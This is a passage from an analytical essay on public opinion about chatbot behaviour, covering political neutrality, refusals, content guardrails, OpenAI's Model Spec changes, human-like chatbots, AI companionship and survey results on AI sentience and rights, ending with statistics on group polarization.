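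The groups are too small to measure how divided people are about the answers, and widening them puts different questions together. With the loosest matching, one group has five messages about Brexit. They include a question about whether Britain was right to leave the European Union, a statement that it should not have left, and a question about whether it should rejoin. A supporter and an opponent of Brexit could each be happy with the answer to their own message, and an analyst who treated all five as the same question would count that as agreement.

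## Whether a chatbot should take sides, and what it may say

People can also disagree about how a chatbot should handle any of these subjects, from abortion to Brexit. It could give a verdict, set out both sides or refuse to discuss the matter. It could also write something one-sided at a user's request, such as a speech for a candidate, which is different from giving its own view. Someone might want help with that speech and still object if the chatbot recommended a candidate unprompted.

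### Opposition to bias and influence

In the abstract, hardly anyone wants a chatbot that takes sides. The clearest evidence comes from PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write instructions for an imaginary AI before they talked to any chatbot. Participants described, in two to five sentences, the traits the AI should always show and anything they did not want to see. Their answers averaged 40 words and mostly covered what came to mind first, so someone who left out a trait may still care about it.

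Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale needed a list of things to count in these texts. One researcher read all 1,500 answers and labelled 400 of them without a preset list. The two then had a language model build its own list as it read, but its labels became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew. They finally adapted an existing list of human values to chatbots, and the same researcher marked each value in each answer as wanted, opposed or mixed. A second person independently marked a tenth of the answers.

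The two people's agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model also coded the whole set. Its agreement with the main coder was 0.51, but this is a weaker check because the main coder had seen the model's labels before making the final pass. At these levels of agreement, small differences between counts mean little.

The count on influence also covers bias, but this matters little because 265 participants were against and only 12 in favour. Opponents gave two main reasons. Some wanted to make up their own minds and asked the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others wanted it to be impartial or objective.

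However, these are different requests, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put both under one label. A person who wants unbiased answers may still welcome a well-reasoned opinion when they ask for one. Few people would request "bias" anyway, because the word implies something bad. The 265 show that people don't want a chatbot to push them or favour one side unfairly, but they show less about whether it may give its opinion when asked.

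Other results from the same participants don't rely on the loaded word. In their instructions, 155 people asked the AI to consider different sources or viewpoints, and only one person opposed this. Kirk and colleagues also had participants rate the importance of summarising multiple viewpoints or worldviews. The average rating was 75.7 out of 100, about 21 points higher than the average for reflecting the participant's own values.

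The participants who complained about bias disagreed about what it was. One objected to models trained mostly on data from Western or developed countries, one to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint", and one to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint. All three would presumably vote for a rule that chatbots must be unbiased, but they could easily disagree about whether a particular answer about immigration followed it.

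### Universal basic income

People's wishes conflict when they judge answers to a single question. On the CoVal prompt about universal basic income and the American economy, participants on average gave a negative rating to the criterion that the answer should take a clear, one-sided stance instead of giving a balanced summary. This is in line with the general opposition to taking sides.

But three of the criteria with positive ratings describe different answers. According to Hitzig and colleagues' list, the chatbot should:

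- present arguments for and against, so that users can reach their own conclusion
- give full details of the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion"
- stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence that the policy would help or hinder the economy

If the evidence favors one side but isn't overwhelming, the criterion about users' own conclusions means the chatbot should only present the arguments. The criterion about "its conclusion", read literally, means it should also say which side the evidence favors. If the evidence were overwhelming, the third criterion would allow a verdict, but the first still would not.

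It is unclear how many people are on each side of this conflict. As with the polygyny prompt, at least seven of the 13 criteria have only one rater each. The wording about "its conclusion" may also be a slip by someone who wanted an ordinary balanced answer.

CoVal-core, the shortened list, removes the conflict. It keeps the criterion that users should form their own conclusion but drops two others, one in which the answer reaches a conclusion and one about overwhelming evidence. A developer who read only this list would think that participants never wanted the chatbot to give a verdict.

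Criteria for a balanced answer can also include people's own views on the policy. One criterion in the full list is that the chatbot should consider a basic income large enough to prevent starvation but too small to pay all the bills, so that people would still look for work. This seems to be a participant's own policy idea. CoVal-core includes a version of it, that the answer should discuss how a subsistence-level basic income can preserve the incentive to work. Supporters of a more generous payment might not consider this criterion neutral.

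### Refusals and disclaimers

Refusing to answer is one way for a chatbot to avoid taking sides, and PRISM participants did not like it. Kirk and colleagues ran a regression on 30,049 answers to opening messages, to estimate how features of an answer's text relate to its score on the 1–100 scale:

| Feature of the answer | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Refuses to engage | −9.0 |
| Names the model or its maker | −3.6 |
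| Contains a disclaimer, such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" | −2.3 |
| Contains line breaks | −10.8 |
| Contains a numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Is 100 characters longer | +2.7 |

Refusals appear to lower an answer's score about four times as much as disclaimers do. But the researchers identified both by searching for stock phrases, and they give "I don't hold personal opinions" as an example of each. If their program counted that phrase as both, the expected score of an answer containing it would be 11.3 points lower. The difference between refusing and disclaiming may therefore be less clear than it looks in the table.

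Line breaks had a larger effect than refusals, and all the measured features together explain only about 6% of the variation in scores. The regression does not adjust for the subject, the participant or the model. Chatbots probably refuse more often on sensitive subjects, where people may give lower scores anyway, and the models that refused most may have had other faults.

Kirk and colleagues also report that about 9% of conversations had at least one refusal among the opening answers, and that participants in these conversations chose an answer that was not a refusal 73% of the time. A person choosing at random from four answers would avoid a refusal 75% of the time if there were one, and 50% of the time if there were two. Without the number of refusals in each conversation, the 73% can't show that people avoided them.

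The rankings of the 21 models may be further evidence that evasiveness lowers a model's ratings more when the subject is controversial. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Claude 2 and its successor, Claude 2.1, gave several evasive answers among the published examples. Asked whether Donald Trump should go to jail, both replied that they had no personal opinion on whether anyone should, and the participant gave them 33 and 32. But Zephyr and Claude differ in many other ways that could also explain their rankings.

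None of these results shows that people want a chatbot to have opinions. The regression doesn't measure whether an answer states an opinion, and someone who dislikes a refusal may want a fair account of both sides. Kirk and colleagues mention that some participants preferred "anti-woke" models that would argue in a debate while others favoured neutrality, but they don't report how many were in each group.

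### Why people who want neutrality disagree about answers

One explanation is that people mean different things by neutrality, as their descriptions of truthfulness suggest. Most PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness used only words like "factual" or "accurate". Of those who explained what they meant, some wanted the AI to collect all the available facts and let users decide. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and one person considered it imperative to give multiple worldviews "equal weight". When most experts agree and much of the public disagrees with them, a chatbot can't both follow the experts and give the two views equal weight.

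This explanation has good support, because participants described the differences in their own words without anyone suggesting them. But they were writing about chatbots in general, and no one has yet shown that people who asked for expert consensus would score the same answer differently from people who asked for equal weight.

People might also want balance on questions of value and a definite answer on questions of fact. The criterion about overwhelming evidence fits this, as do requests for several viewpoints only when "there is no consensus". If so, a developer could satisfy nearly everyone by sorting questions into the two types.

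People disagree about which questions have a factual answer. Whether a basic income would help the economy depends partly on what one counts as help, even though the question sounds factual. Medical facts can be contentious too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. In one, a person asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. We can't tell from one case how common this reaction is, but anyone who reacts this way will think a chatbot is taking sides even when it only states the facts.

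Or perhaps people dislike evasion more than they dislike opinions. Refusals did score lower in PRISM, but there is no comparable figure for answers that take a side. The closest evidence is the American experiment described earlier, in which moving from one-sided to balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10%. The drop would probably have been larger if people mainly wanted the chatbot to take their side. Many seem to have accepted a balanced answer as long as it had some substance.

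These explanations are compatible, and each probably applies to some people. Researchers could estimate their importance by asking the same people to rate four answers to each of a set of factual and moral questions: a verdict, an account of both sides, an account of both sides followed by a verdict, and a refusal. If evasion is the main problem, the refusal should do badly on both types of question and the account of both sides should do well. If people want verdicts only on facts, adding a verdict to the account should raise ratings on factual questions and lower them on moral ones.

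### Limits on what a chatbot may produce

People disagree more openly about guardrails on content, with 106 participants in favour, 38 opposed and 18 mixed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no opposition to the aim of protecting people. In their coding, 319 participants wanted the AI to keep people free from danger and 10 had mixed views.

Supporters of safety and guardrails asked for warnings before violent or sexual material, age-appropriate answers, and no help for people who want to harm others. Opponents called chatbots' answers "watered down" and described the restrictions as censorship. Some objected to political correctness or too much concern for people's feelings, and one thought the AI should allow "supposed 'hate speech'".

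The participants with mixed views often had practical complaints. Some had seen a chatbot flag their fiction as harmful. Others wanted to adjust how strict the chatbot was, or to get a warning they could override. One participant had asked a chatbot to play a transphobic parent so they could practise coming out, and it refused. A rule against transphobic content would usually protect people like this participant, but here it prevented them from practising with the chatbot.

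PRISM's importance ratings also suggest that people differ more about safety than about accuracy. On average, people rated the importance of safe responses that don't risk harm at 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. They rated the importance of factual responses at 89, with a standard deviation of 16. Some people may have rated safety low because they don't expect a chatbot to harm anyone, not because they oppose guardrails.

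Many participants attached conditions to their instructions. One did not want abusive language "unless expressly requested", and several wanted age-appropriate answers for children. A developer can meet these conditions with settings and age checks. Other instructions had no exceptions. One person wanted the AI never to refuse to discuss a topic, and another wanted it never to recommend anything underhanded, unfair or illegal. A chatbot could just about follow both by discussing crimes without recommending them, but people would still argue over when discussing a crime becomes helping someone commit it.

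Only 11% of participants mentioned guardrails, so these counts can't show how the public as a whole would vote. People who had noticed or run into the restrictions were probably more likely to mention them.

### Comparing the public with OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 study covered both kinds of dispute, since its prompts came from parts of the Model Spec on objectivity and on political and sexual content. To find out whether participants' rankings matched the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a language model that is given the Spec and the same four answers participants saw, and ranks the answers by how well they follow the Spec. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking, which works through a problem before it answers.

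On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. To see where they differed, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade each conversation's relevance to each section of the Spec from 1 to 5, then calculated agreement for each section using only the conversations graded 5. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity, expressing uncertainty and not overstepping. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

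But these figures measure how far participants' preferences are from the Spec, not how much participants disagree with each other. Suppose agreement means that a participant and the ranker prefer the same one of two answers. If participants split 80/20 on every pair and the ranker always prefers the majority's answer, agreement is 80%. It is also 80% if participants are unanimous on every pair and the ranker prefers the other answer on a fifth of the pairs.

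High agreement limits how divided people can be. On each pair, a ranker can agree with no more people than are in the majority, so 80% agreement would mean that the majorities averaged at least 80%. Low agreement, as on sexual content, could mean that participants were split or that most of them agreed with each other but not with the Spec.

The ranker is another source of uncertainty. OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret the Spec differently. For example, the statement that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to quite different rankings. The ranker was also trained on human preference data, so it might place a popular answer first even where the Spec gives no guidance, which would inflate the agreement. Running the same model without the Spec would help to show how much of the 80% agreement is due to the Spec.

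### The changes OpenAI adopted and rejected

OpenAI used the gaps to draft changes to the Spec. In one method, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and checked whether the ranker's choices then matched the participants' more closely. In the other, a researcher read the preferences and proposed changes, and a language model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method would be hard to use with many more participants.

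The study focused on preferences that participants shared, so a topic that split them evenly was unlikely to produce a proposal. This makes the list of proposals a poor guide to what divides people. OpenAI was also less willing to change the higher-ranking rules in the Spec, which take priority over what users and developers ask for.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one adopted change and two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three decisions:

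| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | The old wording was less clear about this |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

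The adopted change is modest. Both the old and new texts allow general persuasive political content, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. A user could ask for a campaign speech under either version, but the new one makes it harder to argue that some politicians or causes are off limits.

Participants wanted fewer restrictions on tailored political content and erotica than OpenAI was ready to accept, even though the Spec was already fairly permissive. OpenAI based the study's prompts on the February 2025 version, which it presented in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* as a commitment to letting people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Participants' views on conspiracy theories are less clear. Neither summary lists a change, and a gap between participants' views and the Spec could mean that they wanted either more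 or less criticism of such theories.

OpenAI's reason for rejecting tailored political content is persuasive. Participants compared four answers to one user's request, so someone reading a few messages written for worried pensioners, for example, had little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent out a million different ones. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants assessed without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent. They might have answered differently if someone had raised these concerns.

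The support for erotica is also hard to interpret. OwnYourAI reports that "a large share of the crowd" was in favour, which could mean a slim majority or nearly everyone. OpenAI inferred this support from how people ranked and discussed particular answers, without asking them about the final proposals. The published summary doesn't show whether erotica was one of the most contested items in the study, though it may well have been.

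OpenAI's later decisions on erotica had more to do with its products than with this study. In October 2025, less than two months after the proposal was deferred, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, notes that the announcement came while the company faced scrutiny over the chatbot's effects on users. By March 2026, OpenAI was retreating from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes problems in testing, including difficulty removing references to incest and bestiality, and a shift toward business customers. Someone who supported erotica for adults in principle could easily have objected to what the test version produced.

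### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI currently makes objectivity the default for its models and lets users change it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever the user wants, while defaults apply until someone asks for something else. A model may adjust its tone or style to hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instructions.

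OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 version, which reorganised the document around five values and kept this approach. 林 (2026) explains in a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, that users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but that a model should not adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it. The new version also includes respect for people's freedom to form their own views, one of the main reasons PRISM participants gave for opposing influence.

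This rule would settle some cases that worry people on both sides. In the abortion audit described earlier, GPT gave strongly liberal users highly pro-abortion answers. If those users had revealed their politics without asking for a liberal view, such answers would break the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

The rule may be hard to apply, because models also have to consider what they know about a user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. A model that remembers a user's religion could reasonably suggest recipes that suit it. If the same user asks whether euthanasia is wrong, the model should presumably not assume that they want a religious answer. But some people would want one,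 such as the PRISM participant who asked for answers "that align with my religious viewpoints". Under the new Spec, this person would have to say so explicitly.

Making the viewpoint adjustable also doesn't settle what an objective answer contains when nobody has asked for a viewpoint. Clear examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the spec's new ones because the right answer is obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Basic income would be a better example, because people who all want an objective chatbot can still disagree about whether it should tell a user which way the evidence leans when the evidence is not overwhelming. CoVal's participants left that question open.

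## Human-likeness, emotion and rights for AI

Whether a chatbot should voice opinions is part of a broader dispute about how much it should resemble a person. A chatbot can sound human without trying to be anyone's friend, and someone can want it to do both while being certain that it feels nothing, so views on these questions should be counted separately. Evidence on human-like manners comes mainly from PRISM participants' written instructions, while evidence on relationships and rights comes mainly from opinion surveys.

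### Acting like a person

In their instructions for an imaginary AI, 229 of the 1,500 PRISM participants brought up whether it should seem human, though nobody had asked them about this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted 131 who wanted human-likeness, 76 who opposed it and 22 with mixed views. They had adapted a list of human values for their count, and they added a category for human-likeness after reading the answers. The original list had no such category, so a questionnaire based on it would have missed the disagreement.

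Supporters of human-like AI complained about "cold and robotic responses" and asked for natural conversation, humour or empathy. Opponents wrote that an AI "should not sound human" or should "maintain a distance", and a few worried that it might replace human relationships.

The count may overstate how much these people disagree, because many of the 131 supporters only asked for a friendly or warm tone, or for an AI that didn't sound like a robot. Friendliness hardly divides people. In a separate category for being helpful, friendly and caring, 348 participants were in favour and 6 against. The boundary between the two categories is also blurry, and the friendliness category was one of those that the two human coders interpreted differently. If half of the 131 wanted only warmth, the opponents of human-likeness would slightly outnumber its supporters. But a few opponents mainly objected to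 too much friendliness, so a stricter count would shrink both sides.

A warm chatbot that openly says it is an AI might satisfy many people in both camps. Anthropic's voters passed a rule that the AI should identify itself as one. However, some PRISM participants knew the chatbot was not a person and still wanted it to pretend to have feelings. One asked the AI to "create the illusion that it can empathize", and another thought that "a false compassion would go a long way" even though AI has no feelings. This pretense is probably what some opponents find creepy.

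Letting users choose how human an AI sounds would settle part of the dispute. One participant wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and a developer could easily make that the default. But a setting wouldn't reassure people who fear that chatbots will replace human relationships, because they worry about what other people will choose.

### The rule that AI should have emotion

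Anthropic's voters judged a shorter and vaguer statement, "AI should have emotion". Huang and colleagues excluded it for low overall agreement, but without vote shares it is unclear how many people voted against it and how many passed.

Voters could reasonably have passed on this statement, because it has at least three meanings. It could mean that developers should build an AI that feels something, that a chatbot should express emotion, or that it should respond to the user's emotions. The moderators removed other proposals as technically infeasible but kept this one, so they may have read it as a rule about how the chatbot talks, though voters could easily have read it differently.

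If most voters took the statement literally, they probably rejected it, since other surveys have found that most Americans oppose creating AI that can feel. If they took it as a request for empathy, the PRISM answers suggest that many would have agreed. The vote is therefore not strong evidence that people don't want AI to have real feelings, and it is weaker evidence that they want chatbots to be cold. The votes are published, and a high rate of passing would support the view that the wording confused people.

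### Friendship and romance

Only 60 PRISM participants (4%) mentioned whether an AI should seek a relationship with its user. Of these, 43 were in favour, 15 were against and 2 had mixed views. With a quarter opposed, the topic is nearly as controversial as human-likeness by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's measure. But the group is small, and people who think to ask a chatbot for companionship are unlikely to be typical.

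In surveys of the general public, acceptance of relationships with AI depends on the kind of relationship and who is having it. In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, while 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Seventy-three percent supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI.

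Of the three topics, AI companions for lonely people are the most contested, if most of the 46% who didn't find them acceptable were opposed rather than undecided. The summary doesn't separate the two groups. Romance with AI looks mostly rejected, and discouraging children's attachment to AI has broad support. Loneliness probably makes a difference because many people would rather a lonely person had an artificial companion than none. Support might well have been lower if the question had been about companions for anyone who wants one.

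The participants may be unusually open to AI, and are likely to be more accepting of AI companions than the general public. Two-thirds said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month. By comparison, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult US citizens, found that 31% never used AI tools, though the two surveys cover different populations.

YouGov asked people whether they themselves had used AI for various purposes or would consider it, and whether they "could ever" form a deep emotional bond or have a romantic relationship with a chatbot companion. In the table, "yes" includes people who had already done so, would consider it, or thought they definitely or probably could.

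| Use of AI or relationship with it | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a personal matter | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Conversation for companionship | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| Therapy | 23% | 72% | 4% |
| A deep emotional bond | 11% | 77% | 12% |
| A romantic relationship | 6% | 86% | 7% |

Americans are almost evenly divided over asking AI for personal advice, but few can imagine becoming attached to it. These answers don't show how many would object to someone else's attachment. In Global Dialogues, 17% accepted AI romance but only 11% would consider it for themselves, so some people accept it for others without wanting it themselves. Many more people seem to feel this way about AI companionship.

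Neither survey included a question about whether the chatbot should encourage a relationship. Someone can accept a lonely neighbour talking to a chatbot every evening but still oppose a chatbot that tells the neighbour it misses him. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's 43 to 15 result is the closest measure of this disagreement, but it is based on very few people.

### Whether AI systems can feel

People can want a human-like chatbot without believing that it is conscious, so surveys need to ask about AI consciousness separately. The most detailed American survey series on this is the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. "Sentient" here means able to have feelings such as pleasure and pain.

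In November 2026, about 17% of 1,344 American adults thought that some current AI was sentient, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The share was also 17% in the 2024 survey of 1,099 adults, in which 45% said that no sentient AI existed and 38% were not sure. Opinion was more evenly split on whether sentient AI was possible, with 35% saying yes, 25% saying no and 40% not sure.

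How many people seem undecided depends on how a survey finds its participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the 2024 sample with 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. On Prolific, 64% said that no sentient AI existed and only 25% were not sure. Prolific participants also had far more experience with AI. For example, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the 2024 sample. Experience may have made them more certain, but demographic differences and familiarity with AI explained little of the overall gap in attitudes between the samples, so researchers can't correct such a sample just by adjusting for age, politics or use of AI.

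Questions about a respondent's own experience produce higher figures. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 36% of Global Dialogues participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. It also describes this result as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious, which overstates it. The question combines two experiences, and a chatbot can seem conscious to someone who doesn't believe it is.

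Participants' own descriptions make it even less likely that the 36% figure means a third of people think chatbots are conscious. Agnew, the project's research director, lists statements that other participants agreed with. One person mentioned a chatbot that claimed to understand human feelings, but others described a useful tool, writing that "the AI was able to give the feedback I expected" or that it did so "by selecting what tasks I need". The figure is better evidence that chatbots often seem perceptive.

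In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults on Prolific in May 2024. They asked how likely AI was to have subjective experience, defined as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. Half of those who answered about the present put the chance at 5% or less, but some gave much higher numbers, which raised the average to 16%. For the year 2100, the median was 60%, and answers varied widely. Many people who would say that today's AI has no subjective experience evidently think a later system could have it.

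### Respect, welfare and legal rights

Surveys about rights usually ask people to imagine an AI that has feelings. The table below shows the 2026 AIMS results. The figures for the moral circle and legal rights come from Gault (2026), *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*. A being is in the moral circle if its interests count morally. The last column is the polarization index, on which an even split scores 1.

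| Position on AI | Agree | Disagree | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be subservient to humans | 85% | 15% | 0.30 |
| There should be a global ban on developing sentient AI | 69% | 31% | 0.62 |
| Sentient AI should be treated with respect | 64% | 36% | 0.72 |
| There should be welfare standards for sentient AI | 51% | 49% | 0.98 |
| AI belongs in the moral circle | 37% | 63% | 0.74 |
| Sentient AI should have legal rights | 31% | 69% | 0.62 |

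The published results give only the share of people who agreed. The table assumes that everyone else disagreed, because Pauketat and colleagues left out people with no opinion when they calculated agreement in earlier waves.

Welfare standards, the closest of these items to protection from cruelty, split Americans almost exactly in half. Most reject legal rights, but the 31% who support them are a large minority, so the issue is still contested. Respect has majority support, perhaps because a person can be polite to an AI without accepting any limit on what its owner may do with it. Supporting welfare standards means accepting such limits, and legal rights might let the AI enforce them.

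The published results don't show how many people had no opinion, and counting them could change whether either side has a majority. If 38% had no opinion, the same share that was unsure in 2024 whether sentient AI existed, then 32% of all respondents would support welfare standards and 30% would oppose them, while 19% would support legal rights and 43% would oppose them. Neither side would have a majority on either item, so it would be misleading to say that most Americans had rejected legal rights. Opponents of legal rights would still outnumber supporters by more than two to one.

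Dreksler and colleagues also found that support depended on the kind of right. They asked about an AI that respondents were confident had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that such an AI should be respected, protected by the law and cared for like a pet. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting or free expression, and for what the researchers call computing rights, such as maintenance and access to energy. Even so, 49% supported computing rights. Large majorities also thought such an AI should have duties, including being held accountable for its actions.

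Many people would apparently accept a law that protects a sentient AI but not one that makes it a citizen. The phrase "legal rights" covers both, so someone who hears it may think of either a vote or a ban on torture. Respondents in Dreksler and colleagues' survey were largely divided over whether society should protect a sentient AI's welfare for its own sake. Their support for protecting AI was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and about the same as for protecting businesses.

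People can also reject rights for sentient AI because they can't take the idea of sentient AI seriously. Gault reports that in the 2026 AIMS survey, almost 70% agreed that most people important to them think AI cannot have feelings. Someone who shares that view may oppose legal rights because they are picturing ChatGPT, even if the question specifies a sentient AI. The Sentience Institute's Janet Pauketat says people react against including sentient AIs in morality "as if they were already here".

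Scientific evidence that AI can feel may change the minds of people who think it can't, but not of people who think even a feeling machine should have no rights. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67%, though answers varied widely. The median estimate of the chance that AI has subjective experience was 5% for existing AI and 60% for 2100. The median respondent may differ between questions, but the results suggest that most people would give today's AI no moral consideration, including many who would give it to a machine they believed could feel.

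All of these results on rights come from the United States. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) cites earlier surveys in which only minorities in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand favoured any legal rights for robots. Those findings agree with the AIMS result, but the earlier surveys asked about robots in general and predate ChatGPT.

### Banning AI that can feel

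Support for a ban on sentient AI also depends on the question asked. In the 2026 AIMS survey, 69% of respondents supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". In 2024, 66% of the main sample and 57% of the Prolific sample did. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked Prolific participants about government bans on AI with subjective experience, 31% agreed and 41% disagreed.

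Part of the gap comes from the answer options. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 28% took neither side. Without them, support for a government ban would be 43%, still well below the 57% for the AIMS ban on Prolific. Opposition to government may account for some of the rest. When the same survey asked whether developers should never choose to build such systems, the shares were reversed, with 41% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Leaving out those who took neither side gives 57% support, the same as in AIMS. The exact match is a coincidence, as each respondent saw only half of these statements and the margin of error is several points. But some people seem to want companies not to build sentient AI and don't want governments to forbid it. This is similar to the split over regulation in the American Polis consultation.

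People can support the ban without being hostile to AI. Some may fear a machine with its own desires, and others may not want companies to create something that can suffer. Fear is probably the more common motive, since 59% of respondents in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity and 14% disagreed, but nobody has measured the two motives separately.

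### Why rating datasets seldom cover AI's status

Rating datasets collect people's scores for answers, which don't directly measure whether those people think AI deserves rights. If a user asks a chatbot whether it can suffer, a rater can mark the reply as clear, evasive or annoying. A rater who thinks AI deserves legal protection and one who finds the idea absurd could both give 80 out of 100 to a well-written reply saying that nobody knows.

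Consultations on rules for AI also collect little opinion on how people should treat AI, because organisers ask how a chatbot should behave. A statement that people should not be cruel to AI is a rule for people, so Anthropic's moderators would probably have removed it as irrelevant.

Relationships with chatbots are also hard to capture in ratings, because attachment can take weeks to develop and a rater typically compares answers within one conversation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that comparing answers doesn't let people separate what they like from what they think is good for the public. For example, a rater may prefer an affectionate reply but still believe that a society full of affectionate chatbots would be worse off.

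Human-likeness shows up more in the data, since answers differ in warmth, humour and talk of feelings. In principle, a researcher could check whether some raters consistently prefer human-like answers and others consistently avoid them. PRISM found that disclaimers about being an AI slightly lowered scores, but this is weak evidence of a preference for human-likeness, because disclaimers can also annoy people who don't want a human-like chatbot.

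Rating datasets could directly cover what a chatbot should say about its own consciousness, which is one part of the dispute about status. Developers disagree about this. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs have no feelings and that nobody should train them to act as though they do. He objects to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which states, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally.

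Neither the AIMS results nor Dreksler and colleagues' survey shows which approach the public prefers. In 2024, 45% of Americans said that no sentient AI existed and 38% were not sure, but these beliefs may not predict which answer people want from an AI. Someone who is unsure may still want a firm denial, for fear that vulnerable users will become attached, and someone who is sure that AI feels nothing may find a scripted denial irritating. Researchers could show the same people a denial, an expression of uncertainty and a claim to have feelings, and separately ask what they believe about AI consciousness. That would show whether people disagree about the answers because of those beliefs or because they have different views of how a machine should talk.

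## Whether the splits follow party, religion or nation

People who dislike human-like chatbots may also dislike content restrictions, and both views may be more common in one party, religion or country than in others. To show that contested items cluster like this, researchers need to have the same people judge several of them, then check whether the judgements correlate with each other and with a recorded trait such as party.

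Suppose half of all voters want strict guardrails and half want the AI to put marginalised communities first. If the same people want both, and most of them are Democrats, both items divide voters by party. If the two views are unrelated, about a quarter of voters will hold each of the four combinations, and someone's vote on one item won't help predict their vote on the other.

Few of the collections can show whether contested items cluster along social lines. In Anthropic's vote, only about 20 people voted on both statements in a typical pair. In PRISM, participants wrote about whatever came to mind. If mentions of human-likeness (229 people) and guardrails (162) were unrelated, only about 25 people would have mentioned both. DICES is more promising, because all 104 raters judged the same 350 conversations. So is Community Alignment, where the median participant judged answers in 26 conversations,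 according to Zhang and colleagues. But there seems to be no published analysis of this question in either dataset. Most of the evidence covers one item at a time, or an average over many items.

### Measuring a division between groups

The between-group share is the fraction of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the groups' averages. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a criterion on CoVal's scale from −10 to +10. Democrats average +3, Republicans average −3, and the ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 5. The overall average is 0, so each party's average is 3 points away from it. The variance between the parties is 3² = 9, the variance within them is 5² = 25, and the between-group share is 9 / (9 + 25), or about 26%.

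The parties' average ratings are on opposite sides of zero, but party accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings. If each party's ratings follow a bell curve, about 27% of its members are on the other party's side.

With yes-or-no votes, a gap between two equal groups also produces a lower share than one might expect:

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Between-group share |
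|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 4% |

A 20-point gap between parties is large for an opinion poll, yet 96% of the variation in such a vote lies within the parties. Groups can therefore differ clearly on an item even when most of the disagreement is within them.

Inconsistent ratings lower the share because they add variation within the groups and mostly leave the group averages alone. If half of the variance within the parties in the first example came from people who would have given a different rating on another day, the share for people's settled views would be 9 / (9 + 12.5), or 42%.

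Small samples have the opposite effect. Even when groups don't really differ, their averages will differ by chance, and the expected share is (*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1) for *k* groups and *n* raters. For two parties and the 17 or so raters of a CoVal prompt, that is about 6%. For ten raters from five countries, it is 44%, so calculating the share item by item in a dataset with ten raters per item could easily make nationality seem to explain nearly half of the disagreement when it explains none.

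### Party

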